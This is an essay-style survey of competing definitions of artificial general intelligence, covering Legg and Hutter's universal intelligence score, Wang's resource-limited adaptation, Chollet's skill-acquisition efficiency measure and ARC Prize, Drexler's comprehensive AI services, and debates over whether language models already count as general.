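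Legg and Hutter knew about this dependence, but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter later showed how large it can be. They took an arbitrary computable agent and designed a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while an agent does what the chosen agent would do, but permanently stops giving rewards once the agent does anything else. On a suitable machine of this kind, even an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum. AIXI also goes wrong if its starting weights come from such a machine. It follows the prescribed behaviour for as long as the rewards are reasonably good, so it never discovers that acting differently wouldn't end them.

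One reply is that these machines are contrived and a natural one would avoid the problem, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Requiring a short translation to and from a standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can reduce AIXI's problem, since an agent that tries other actions may learn they are safe. But exploration is dangerous when some actions really are disastrous, and it doesn't fix the score. A universal intelligence score is therefore meaningful only alongside the reference machine used to calculate it. Some comparisons should still hold on any reasonable machine, such as ranking a basic learner above an agent that acts at random.

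Critics also object that the score gives too much weight to simple environments. In the original example, the left-button environment supplies about 84 per cent of the learner's score. A realistic simulation of an accountant's job would need a very long program, so success at it would add almost nothing to an agent's total. Legg and Hutter suggest that a human might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. If so, the score would fit poorly with Wang's demand that a definition suit ordinary people.

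Some bias towards simplicity is unavoidable, however. There are infinitely many environments but only a finite number below any given level of complexity, so the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity rises for their sum to be finite. Occam's razor doesn't settle how quickly they should shrink. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) argues that simplicity is a property of how a rule is written, while success on new cases depends on what the rule allows. He prefers the least restrictive hypothesis that still meets the requirements. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, this method generalised 110 to 500 per cent better than choosing the simplest hypothesis. This is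 evidence, though from a small domain, that the simplest hypothesis isn't always the best choice.

The universal score also can't be calculated exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs that describe environments, testing the agent in each one and weighting the results by program length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged that building a practical test was "not straightforward".

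José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague had already designed a related but more limited test, the C-test, in the 1990s. It uses letter puzzles and a measure of complexity that is computable because it includes running time. One puzzle of complexity 12 asks for the next letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the sequence alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. The C-test gave reasonable results with people, but it measures only prediction and never requires the test-taker to act. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a version that uses language models as the reference.

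Legg and Hutter use a comparison with randomness to defend having a definition that nobody can test exactly. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Definitions of AGI based on a fixed set of tasks have the same weakness. But the comparison is a better defence of the concept than of its usefulness, because a company that wants to know which of two products is more general still needs a test.

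### Working with limited knowledge and resources

Wang thinks AIXI is the wrong ideal because it needs unlimited computing power. For him, intelligence is an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. He means that the system has roughly constant speed and memory, that new tasks can arrive at any moment, that answers lose value if they come late, and that the system can't refuse a task just because its content is unfamiliar. An emergency doctor works in much this way, since a new patient may arrive before the doctor has finished with the last one and may have symptoms the doctor has never seen.

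Under these conditions, no system can guarantee a correct or optimal answer. It can only do its best with past experience and improve as it gains more. Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or a sorting program. He accepts that a fixed ability is often simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. Intelligence is more useful when the environment changes, but slowly enough that past experience still helps.

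Legg and Hutter had considered definitions like Wang's and called the mention of resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if resource limits are unavoidable, every real machine has them and the definition needn't mention them, while if they turned out to be avoidable, it would be odd to deny that an enormously powerful machine was intelligent. Nor, they said, would a rat with human-level learning and problem solving be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They regarded efficiency as a key goal of AI research, but not as part of intelligence.

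The first half of their argument is weaker than it looks. In their framework, the agent and the environment take turns, so nothing in the environment changes while the agent computes its next action. Two machines that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second over each action and the other takes a year. The limits exist whether or not a definition mentions them, but the universal score ignores their effects. Wang replies that every intelligence test that he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility. His criticism that an agent in this framework can change its rewards but not its environment is less convincing, because each observation can depend on everything the agent has done. An agent could burn down the building it is in, for example, though it couldn't change the rules that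 connect actions to their consequences.

There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits or fewer, and 100 bits is only enough for about a dozen letters of ordinary text. A computer that checked a billion billion of these strings every second would need about 80,000 years to finish. A real system therefore can't hold every possible model and use evidence to choose among them. Unlike AIXI, it has to decide which possibilities to consider, when to stop thinking and what to forget. It also has to produce many of its models or procedures when it needs them. Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) combines small built-in reasoning steps into a new procedure for each instance of a problem. He says it can't simply select a program from a given set.

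*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) also includes limits, such as those on energy and memory, in its definition. It describes intelligence as a capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction and control, whether that structure is learned or evolved.

### Trying and succeeding

In Wang's definition, a system adapts if it adjusts its behaviour sensibly in the light of past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Legg and Hutter partly agree. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?". He hands over the note after every "Yes" and keeps it after every "No". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say "Yes", but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says it this time. A player too dim to notice the pattern might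 say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that "Yes" was still the intelligent answer. But their score averages over all environments, and a sensible player will do better than a dim one in most simple ones, whereas Wang's definition doesn't require success even on average.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people judge animals or human experts. This seems right for a practical definition, because an observer can't easily tell a system that adapts sensibly but fails from one that doesn't adapt at all.

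Wang's later paper, *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), distinguishes a system's current skill from the rate at which its skill grows, and identifies intelligence with the rate. If one program scores 90 on a varied set of tasks both today and a year from now, while another improves from 20 to 60, the first has more skill but the second has more intelligence. Among people, current skill is a fair guide to learning ability because they are born with similar abilities. Computers have no common starting point, so a high score may reflect only what their designers built in. Wang concludes that no single test can settle how intelligent a system is, although each can provide some evidence. A fair comparison of rates would also have to give both programs the same amount of practice, which François Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency tries to account for.

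### The artificial scientist

Wang's definition has no threshold, so a dog counts as intelligent to some degree. Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation, but says an AGI must adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. This threshold again refers to people, but only to mark a point on the scale. Bennett's "artificial scientist" would choose what to investigate, plan and carry out useful experiments, and learn about cause and effect. It would also have to balance gathering knowledge against using what it already knows.

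Bennett includes two kinds of efficiency: how much data and how much energy a system needs to adapt. If one system learns to identify a disease from fifty scans and another needs five million, the second may be equally accurate on common cases but is less adaptable. Bennett argues that it will also be worse with unusual cases, because there are few examples of them to learn from. An artificial scientist would often have few examples, since research deals with things nobody has seen before.

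Bennett also objects to scoring a program on its own, as Legg and Hutter do. The same program can succeed on one machine and fail on another, and the people who judge the results are part of its environment. He therefore treats the program, its body and its surroundings as a single system. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, raises a related difficulty about programs that generate pictures, which often have no clear environment or reward. A person could supply the reward by rating each picture, but the score would then depend on that person's taste.

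Bennett counts one such system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some more. This avoids the problem of weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked. By this rule, a machine that could design better drug trials than any human scientist but couldn't dig a fossil out of a cliff would be neither more nor less adaptable than a palaeontologist.

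## The claim that general intelligence builds a model for each new problem

Unlike AIXI, a real machine can't start with a model of every possible problem, so it has to get many of its models when the problems arise. Under the model-building claim, this practical need becomes a criterion, and a system is general if it can generate an adequate task-specific model for any problem someone gives it.

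Worded this way, the claim gives a sufficient condition for generality. A stronger version adds that every general system must build models. Leike and Hutter's lookup table is a counterexample to the stronger version because it is general but builds no models. But such a table would be too large for anyone to make, so the stronger version may still hold for every real machine, even though it fails as a definition.

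### What "any", "generate" and "model" could mean

If "any problem" means every possible problem, the claim describes universality, and people don't qualify. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that people would be nearly hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine (an idealised computer) would do. "Any problem" could instead mean every problem that people can solve. People then qualify by definition, and a machine doesn't have to solve problems that no person can. On the weakest reading, the phrase means every problem that the system meets in practice. A mail-sorting machine might meet that standard for twenty years and then fail when the town redraws its postal districts, so whether it counted as general would depend as much on the town as on the machine.

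"Generate" is also ambiguous. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. A system could write and train a new program, combine things it already knows about buses, weather and working hours, or choose from a set of standard models. Automated machine-learning software does roughly the last of these. It tries several kinds of statistical model on part of the hospital's records and keeps the one that best predicts the rest. Such software already satisfies a modest version of the claim, but only after someone has turned the problem into a table of records with a column to predict. Deciding what to record and predict may be the harder part.

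The distinction between selecting a program and generating one disappears when the list of options is long enough. Any system that builds programs can be described mathematically as choosing from the set of all programs, even if it doesn't store that set in memory. Storing the set wouldn't help much, because picking one particular 1,000-bit program from a list of all 1,000-bit programs takes about 1,000 bits of information, as much as writing the program down. Selection is easier than generation only when the designers have already shortened the list.

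The result could be a model that predicts what will happen or a program that does the job. In a card game, the model would predict what is likely to follow from playing each card, while the program would only output the card to play. If the aim changes to losing tricks, a player with the model can plan again at once, but a player with only the program has to learn again.

The definition of "adequate" needs a limit on time or practice as well as a standard of quality. A computer that runs every possible program in parallel, adding longer ones as it goes, will eventually find a solution to any problem that has one, provided it can check the answers. Without a limit on time, it would satisfy the claim for an enormous range of problems, even though most of them would take it longer than a human lifetime to solve.

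### Wasps, theorems and a module for acquiring skills

The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* argues for the claim at length, using "strong AI" loosely to mean AGI. It opens with the example of the Sphex wasp, which stuns crickets to feed its young. The wasp drags a cricket to the edge of its nest, goes in to check for problems, then comes out and takes the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket away during the check, the wasp drags it back to the edge and checks again. Observers have seen it do this up to 40 times. A wasp with a model of the situation could infer that the nest was still clear.

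One extra rule, such as "don't check twice", would also stop the wasp from repeating its check. The example therefore supports model-building only if there are too many possible disturbances for anyone to write a rule for each. The essay argues that designers can't foresee every situation, because situations are combinations of pieces and the number of combinations is practically unlimited. Its solution is a system that learns models of the pieces and combines them as needed, as an early human might have combined a rock and a stick into a hammer.

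Equations show what combining models involves. Given 3x + 4 = y and x = 15 + z, substituting the second into the first gives y = 3z + 49, a model of how y depends on z that neither equation contained. This works because x means the same thing in both. According to the essay, parts that fit together this neatly are much harder to find in neural networks. Even a shared vocabulary may not suit every purpose, since petrol is a fuel to a driver, a taxable item to a treasury and a cause of warming to a climate scientist. The essay returns to Searle's Chinese room to make the same point, that nobody could write rule books for every future situation, so an AI would have to write them as it went along.

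The Gradient also compared the AI of its day to the wasp, a comparison that fits newer systems poorly. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and games, has since watched an OpenAI model work out the rules of new games and write them down in its own notation.

Readers of LessWrong had argued about a similar idea in 2013, in the comments under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post presenting a paper on AI systems that modify themselves. One commenter thought a general intelligence could construct algorithms in many domains, which the impressive AI programs of the time could not do. The commenter compared AI research to proving famous theorems one by one, saying that progress on one theorem might help slightly with another, but a program that could prove thousands of them would be a different sort of achievement.

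Others denied that the difference was so sharp. One commenter replied that people also choose a problem and then design an algorithm for it, so it was unclear how a general intelligence would differ from a field that kept producing task-specific algorithms. The commenter also pointed out that a single algorithm gave the best known approximations for a whole class of problems in which the aim is to violate as few constraints as possible. Someone could call that class one more narrow task, but they could say the same of ever larger classes until they reached human intelligence. Another commenter's office-mate had never taken a linguistics class but was building a program to interpret the meaning of sentences, which suggested that the methods were already fairly general and needed only some tuning for each task.

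These replies show that AI researchers had general methods, but not that their programs did. The office-mate, not the sentence-reading program, decided how to apply the method to language. The whole field, if counted as one system, constructed algorithms across domains in 2013, but researchers did most of that work rather than the software.

A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggested that if anything resembles a module for general intelligence, it is probably one for acquiring skills. Such a module would not be generally intelligent on its own, but it could build specialised ones, each suited to one domain. The commenter thought that people work in much this way, within limits. They can acquire a skill if they can map it onto a kind of thinking that comes naturally to the brain. The commenter added that someone with a few more natural kinds of thinking might seem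 superintelligent.

The post raises a difficulty for any such module. A general ability to write special-purpose programs might require a general understanding of problems, in which case the module would be another name for the general intelligence it was supposed to explain. Another commenter imagined an AI that was excellent at making specialised intelligences but terrible at deciding which ones to make. This AI would satisfy the model-building claim, because the claim doesn't require judgement about which problems deserve solving.

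### How a builder chooses between models

A system that builds candidate models also has to choose between them. A program that prints the digits 1001011010010101 fits those sixteen digits perfectly but doesn't predict the seventeenth. The system therefore needs a way to judge whether a model will hold for new data. Engineers usually hold back some of the data and test the model on it. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver also considers running time, and reuses earlier solutions as parts of later ones.

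It is hard to say which preference suits the real world better. Asking whether the known laws of physics resemble short programs or fast ones doesn't settle the question, because answering requires a way to tell real patterns from accidental ones, and the rival preferences disagree about how to do that. A system that builds models can't get all its standards from building them, so it has to start with some assumptions, and a fair measure of its intelligence has to take those into account.

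### Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave the most exact version of the claim in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition that grew out of his work, he thought of AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve new problems that nobody explicitly designed it for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a short dialogue about his definition, quotes him as saying that intelligence is a process and skill is its output.

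His framework assigns the process and the output to two different programs. The "intelligent system" learns, and the "skill program" that it produces does the task. Training is a loop:

1. The intelligent system produces a skill program from what it currently knows.
2. The task presents a situation, such as a hand of cards.
3. The skill program responds, for example by playing a card.
4. The task returns a score and some feedback.
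5. The intelligent system updates what it knows and produces a new skill program.

After training ends, the last skill program runs on new situations without further help from the intelligent system. In the terms used here, the skill program is a task-specific model. It must perform the task, but it need not represent how the task works.

Chollet measures knowledge using the Kolmogorov complexity from the previous section. H(Sol) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill at the task. H(Sol | X) is the number of further bits needed to write that program for someone who already has X. Three quantities follow:

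- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system's initial state already supplies: P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial state)] / H(Sol).
- **Experience** is the useful new information that the system receives during training. At each step, it is the number of bits by which the new data shortens what remains to be found, given the system's state at the time. E is the sum over all steps, divided by H(Sol).
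- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing for someone who has both the system's initial state and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations: GD = H(Sol | training solution, initial state) / H(Sol).

The measure of intelligence combines them:

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C) \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

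- T is one task, and the scope is the set of tasks on which the system is being judged.
- θ (theta) is the required level of skill at the task, and ω (omega) is a weight for how much that skill matters.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training. The sum includes only those that bring the system up to the required skill, and Pr(C) is the probability of each.

A system therefore scores highly if it reaches the required skill on tasks very different from its training, with little relevant starting knowledge and little relevant experience. ARC Prize still quotes Chollet's summary that intelligence is a measure of "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks".

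Suppose three systems end up playing a new card game equally well, and the shortest program that plays at their level is 1,000 bits long. The first system learns from a rules sheet and five practice hands. The second never sees the rules and plays 100,000 hands. The third starts with a finished program for the game.

| | Reader | Driller | Preloaded system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
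| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |

The reader and the driller both start with 200 of the 1,000 bits, which cover suits and taking turns. The reader gets the other 800 from the rules sheet and retains them. The driller retains so little from each hand that it has to receive the same information repeatedly, for a total of 4,800 bits. The two also differ in how far they have to generalise. A program could play five practice hands perfectly while ignoring most of the rules, so it would be 500 bits short of a full solution. A program that handles 100,000 hands is almost a full solution. With θ and ω both set to 1 and training that always succeeds, the reader scores fifty times as much as the driller, and the preloaded system scores zero.

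Definitions based on current ability would give all three the same mark, and the universal score gives full credit for stored solutions.

In this formula, experience counts against a system only if it bears on the task. A language model trained on a trillion words, none of which help with the card game, has the same priors for the game as an untrained model. But a discussion of the game's strategy in its training data would count against it. An outsider often can't tell whether the training data included such a discussion.

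Nobody can calculate Chollet's score exactly, and like the universal score it doesn't account for computing time or energy. It depends on which tasks are in scope and how much weight each gets. *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to it.

Unlike the plain model-building claim, the formula treats intelligence as a matter of degree, limits it to a stated scope, and counts prior knowledge and practice against the score. The computer that runs every possible program satisfies the plain claim on a vast range of problems. But if it learns about a task only by testing its guesses, it may need an enormous number of attempts, which would lower its score.

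Chollet later applied the idea to OpenAI's o3, a language model. In remarks quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he described o3 as generating and executing its own programs for new tasks. These programs were chains of reasoning in ordinary language, and o3 searched for good ones guided by what its underlying model had learned. This stretches the word "program", since a paragraph of instructions may work only for the model that wrote it. But programs in ordinary language make the claim easier to check, because an observer can at least read them.

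### ARC Prize's definition of AGI

ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests that grew out of Chollet's paper. One of its web pages defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. ARC Prize's most recent definition, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, is the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This settles two of the ambiguities in the model-building claim, because it limits "any" to what people can learn and limits practice to the amount a person would need.

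This definition also avoids a problem with definitions based on human abilities, which require choosing either a single adult or all the world's specialists combined as the standard. A typical student could learn to interpret X-rays or draft contracts, though no student has time to learn every profession. A machine could match that ability to learn without already having every professional's skills. It is still unclear whose ability to learn should be the standard, which matters for skills such as grandmaster chess that few people could ever acquire.

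In ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series, a player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions. ARC Prize says the games require four abilities: exploring, turning observations into a model that predicts what will happen, working out the goal, and planning. Model-building is therefore only one of the four, and the model-building claim leaves out working out the goal. To measure efficiency, ARC Prize counts the actions a player needs to complete each level and compares this with the median for members of the public who completed it. The action count is a practical stand-in for experience in Chollet's formula. ARC Prize tries to equalise priors by designing games that require only "core knowledge", the basic concepts that nearly all people share.

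Aguilera Briones objects that this approach may define AGI too narrowly around one class of abstract puzzle, so that a test measures skill at those puzzles rather than general intelligence. The objection applies more to the tests than to the formula, whose scope could include plumbing or tax law. ARC Prize partly agrees. It doesn't call OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra AGI, even though the model has completed almost all of ARC-AGI-3 in one test set-up, typically with fewer actions than people need. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks.

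Aguilera Briones also finds that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to do well on assigned tasks. The wording about acquiring skills suggests that it is, but the latest test includes goal-setting, which suggests that ARC Prize wants somewhat more. Even in that test, the player only has to discover a goal that the game's designer chose.

### Services that develop new services

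In Chollet's framework, one intelligent system produces the skill programs. K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of systems could produce them instead. He thought most writing about advanced AI wrongly pictured it as a single mind with its own goals. He suggested starting from the research and development that produces AI systems and from the services they provide, such as translation.

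Research and development is a set of tasks, so AI systems can increasingly take it over. Some systems would then help to improve the technology that produces others. Drexler expected this to lead towards "comprehensive AI services", a collection of services that covers nearly every task, including the development of new services. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a January 2019 workshop, summarizes the argument as "Automated service development is general intelligence."

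Suppose a hospital buys a new type of scanner and needs software to interpret its images. One service might gather and label examples, another train a network on them, another look for errors and another install the result. The finished software could be narrow, able to interpret those scans well but not to build anything else. None of the services would have to be general either, but together they could produce software for the next scanner too.

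This arrangement depends on separating learning from competence, which Drexler thought standard definitions of superintelligence confuse. In a person, the two always go together, because the same brain learns to drive and does the driving. But a company can pool the experience of a fleet of driverless cars, train one improved program centrally and install it in every car, so no individual car needs to be able to learn. Drexler concluded that a system can gain new abilities without modifying itself, and that agents are one kind of product such services could provide, not the source of progress.

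Drexler's standard is also stricter than some of the work-based definitions, because a fixed collection of narrow programs would fail it unless the collection could produce another program for a new occupation. It is harder to decide where the system ends. If engineers still have to notice that a service is needed, specify it and repair its failures, then the general system includes the engineers, as the AI field did in the LessWrong exchange. Drexler wanted people to guide the goals, so his services could count as general on their own only if their technical development no longer needed human help. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which followed several conversations with Drexler, called his ideas important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions.

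### One compact algorithm or many specialised ones

People who agree that a general intelligence builds specialised models can still disagree about what builds them. On the compact view, an algorithm that is not made up of specialised parts can work efficiently on all or most real-world problems. On the ensemble view, no such algorithm exists, or it would be hopelessly slow, and wide-ranging ability always comes from combining many narrow procedures. An ensemble could be fixed, or it could include a way of adding new procedures. Both an expandable ensemble and a compact algorithm that learns a separate model for each domain fit the model-building claim.

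The views lead to different expectations about how intelligence would improve. If intelligence is compact, a better algorithm should improve predictions about weather, share prices and illness. In a fixed ensemble, someone would have to improve each procedure separately. In an expandable ensemble, a better builder would mainly help the system learn new subjects faster, and would not make it much better at subjects it had already mastered. Progress might then be slower than on the compact view, because a gain in one field would do little for the others.

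Years of chess practice do little to improve a person's Go. This shows that much human knowledge is specialised, but not that the method of acquiring it is, so it doesn't favour ensembles over a compact algorithm. A compact algorithm would also have to learn facts about chess positions, and those facts would be just as useless in Go. A better test would be whether mastering several subjects makes the next unrelated one quicker to learn.

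Sceptics of the compact view also argue that if one simple algorithm could efficiently solve a wide variety of problems, programmers would have found it by now and would be using it in everything from calculators to image recognition. One answer is that the algorithm might be useful only to a system that already has a detailed model of the world, which a calculator doesn't. But then the algorithm would account for less of the system's intelligence than the compact view suggests.

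Which view is right depends partly on the world. Searching for a good solution is like looking for the highest point in a landscape. If the landscape is one broad hill with some rough ground, a simple rule such as "keep going up" works nearly everywhere. If it is a flat plain with a hundred thin spikes, a searcher has to find each spike separately. The real world seems to have some of both. A few physical laws apply everywhere, but languages, diseases and legal systems each have peculiarities that come from their history. A general method for learning specialised models would suit such a world better than a single all-purpose model or a fixed set of specialised ones.

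An ensemble also needs a way to combine its parts. Commenters under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* noted that the weighted majority algorithm does this well when all the parts predict the same thing. It gives each predictor a vote and reduces the weight of those that turn out to be wrong. It is less clear how to combine parts that deal with different things. One commenter gave the example of Columbus, who had to divide his time between charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew when planning his expedition. A specialist in each could advise him, but somebody still had to compare the value of an extra week at court with that of a week checking the hulls. Another commenter replied that all prediction problems are the same in principle, because any of them can be rewritten as predicting the next digit in a string of ones and zeros. That is true, but rewriting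 the problems this way doesn't show how to divide time between different tasks.

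## Two opposing views: one broad system is enough, or specialised systems are better

Researchers disagree with the model-building claim for two different reasons. Some think that one system with broad enough training is already general and doesn't need to build a separate model for each task. Others think that specialised systems perform better, so a general system is the wrong goal. A hospital that has to read scans, write up consultations and plan nurses' shifts could follow the first group and buy one AI system for all three tasks, or follow the second and buy a specialised product for each.

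### Language models as general systems

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made the case for one broad system. They argued that people would one day recognise the chatbots of 2023, such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the first AGI, much as they now recognise ENIAC, from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was already general, because its users could program it for many kinds of calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig likewise saw the chatbots' invented court cases and mistakes in simple arithmetic as flaws in a general system.

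They listed five ways in which the models were general: the topics they covered, the tasks they did, the kinds of input they took, the languages they used and their ability to follow new instructions. Following new instructions matters most for the model-building claim because it depends on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from examples or instructions in its input while its trained parameters stay the same. For example, a user can explain that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some. A model that has never seen the word could answer "give" and "take".

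Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish general systems from narrow ones by in-context learning, which extends a system's range from the tasks in its training data to anything a user can describe. A system that engineers train on a hundred chosen tasks is still narrow, because the engineers had to think of each task first.

Their claim covers only information tasks that people can do, that a user can set in ordinary language and that someone can score, so it excludes physical work such as plastering a wall. "Competently" was also a generous word for the models of 2023, since Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of chatbots as only "Emerging" at most tasks. The two groups largely agreed about how broad the models were, but disagreed about whether such a low level of performance was enough.

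Agüera y Arcas has since made that separation explicit. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published after OpenAI's announcements of September 2026, reports Agüera y Arcas's view that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. A language model trains only to predict the next word of a text, but doing this well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. For example, to continue "The train left at 9.40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at" correctly, a model has to add 35 minutes to 9.40.

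This argument works best for a perfect predictor. Sentences that depend on addition make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model could predict most words well and still add badly, as the models of 2023 did. Researchers have to measure how much ability a model gains by learning language, because they can't infer it from the training task.

Musser notes that brain damage can leave someone unable to speak or understand words but still able to do maths, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no such clean separation between language and other kinds of thought, and that they can call on other software where they are weak. This last point brings him closer to the model-building claim than he may intend, because a language model that plans the nurses' shifts by writing and running a short scheduling program has built a task-specific model.

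In a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he said that a Google chatbot called LaMDA had changed his mind in 2021. It was very weak by present standards, but it could write a short working function that wasn't in its training data and apply a term a user had just defined. He had expected general intelligence to need some special ingredient, but he found none in the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. He thinks the transformer is simply well suited to training on a huge scale. He does think today's models lack long-term memory. They can take in a text as long as *The Lord of the Rings* at once, but he says this isn't equivalent.

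Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would still learn and reason better. Bach's objection matters little if generality means the range of tasks a system can do. But if generality means the ability to learn efficiently, as Chollet thinks, good performance by a system that has already read about most tasks is weaker evidence of generality than it seems.

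### The *Nature* comment and its critics

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego went further, arguing in a comment in *Nature* that language models already have human-level general intelligence. They defined this as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Erika Johnson explains in the university's account that they required strong performance in each of a broad range of subjects, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They didn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. They also didn't require a humanlike design or superhuman ability.

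Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, including the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human by exchanging text. In one such test, GPT-4.5 was judged to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than the human participants were. The second tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues placed the models of early 2026 on the first two tiers and thought this was enough to count as general intelligence, because we credit people with it on much weaker evidence.

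Critics had said that language models lack a model of the world. The philosophy blog Daily Nous' post about the comment, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes the reply that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen under different conditions. By this standard, a chatbot that can work out what would happen if two nurses missed a night shift has a model of the ward, however it gets the answer.

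The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being at all intelligent. He also argued that knowing how a system produces its answers is legitimate evidence. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that the shop may also stock convincing imitations. Maudlin conceded that the table would be impossibly large, so a real machine that answers a huge range of new questions must be doing something more efficient, though we can't tell what from its answers alone.

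Chen and colleagues also denied that slow learning counts against a system. They wrote that a chess master who took ten years to become one is just as good a player as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but definitions based on learning are meant to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Someone who needs ten years to master each new game will master about four in a working life, compared with as many as forty for someone who needs one year.

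*Nature* also published replies, including one by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. A longer version of it, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that high marks on standard tests don't show flexibility, partly because companies train their models on similar questions. Some of its examples of what AI couldn't do, particularly in mathematics, are already out of date. Its more lasting point is that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about anything else. In one comparison, people and language models often reached the same verdicts on news sources, but when the evidence was thin, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident.

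In that comparison, the difference appeared in what people and models did in harder cases, so the result also supports testing behaviour more carefully. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had similarly argued in 2023 that if a system can pass a test without deserving to, critics should improve the test rather than add a rule about how the system must be built.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say economic definitions of AGI depart from the term's original meaning. But the earliest known definition, Gubrud's in 1997, was already about replacing people in industrial and military work.

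Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes, because nobody fully understands how the human mind works, whereas engineers know that a language model works by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this mechanism explains the model's behaviour, so there is no need to credit it with intelligence. He would accept a machine as an AGI only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it did, which excludes any machine that its engineers completely understood, however capable. We can also know that a model predicts text without knowing how it makes its predictions. It might recall a similar passage or work the answer out from a representation of the problem.

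### In-context learning as model-building

If a language model forms such a representation while reading a prompt, then the "one broad system" of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig builds a model for each task, though the model is hidden and is discarded afterwards.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes in-context learning in a similar way. The examples in a prompt act like temporary training data. The network's parameters store a general procedure, while its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, store information about the current task. In Chollet's framework, the trained network would be the intelligent system, and its state after reading the prompt would be the skill program.

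*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea a mathematical form. In a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from across the text and passes the result to a second layer, which multiplies it by fixed weights. The paper shows that adding a prompt has the same effect as leaving it out and changing those weights slightly.

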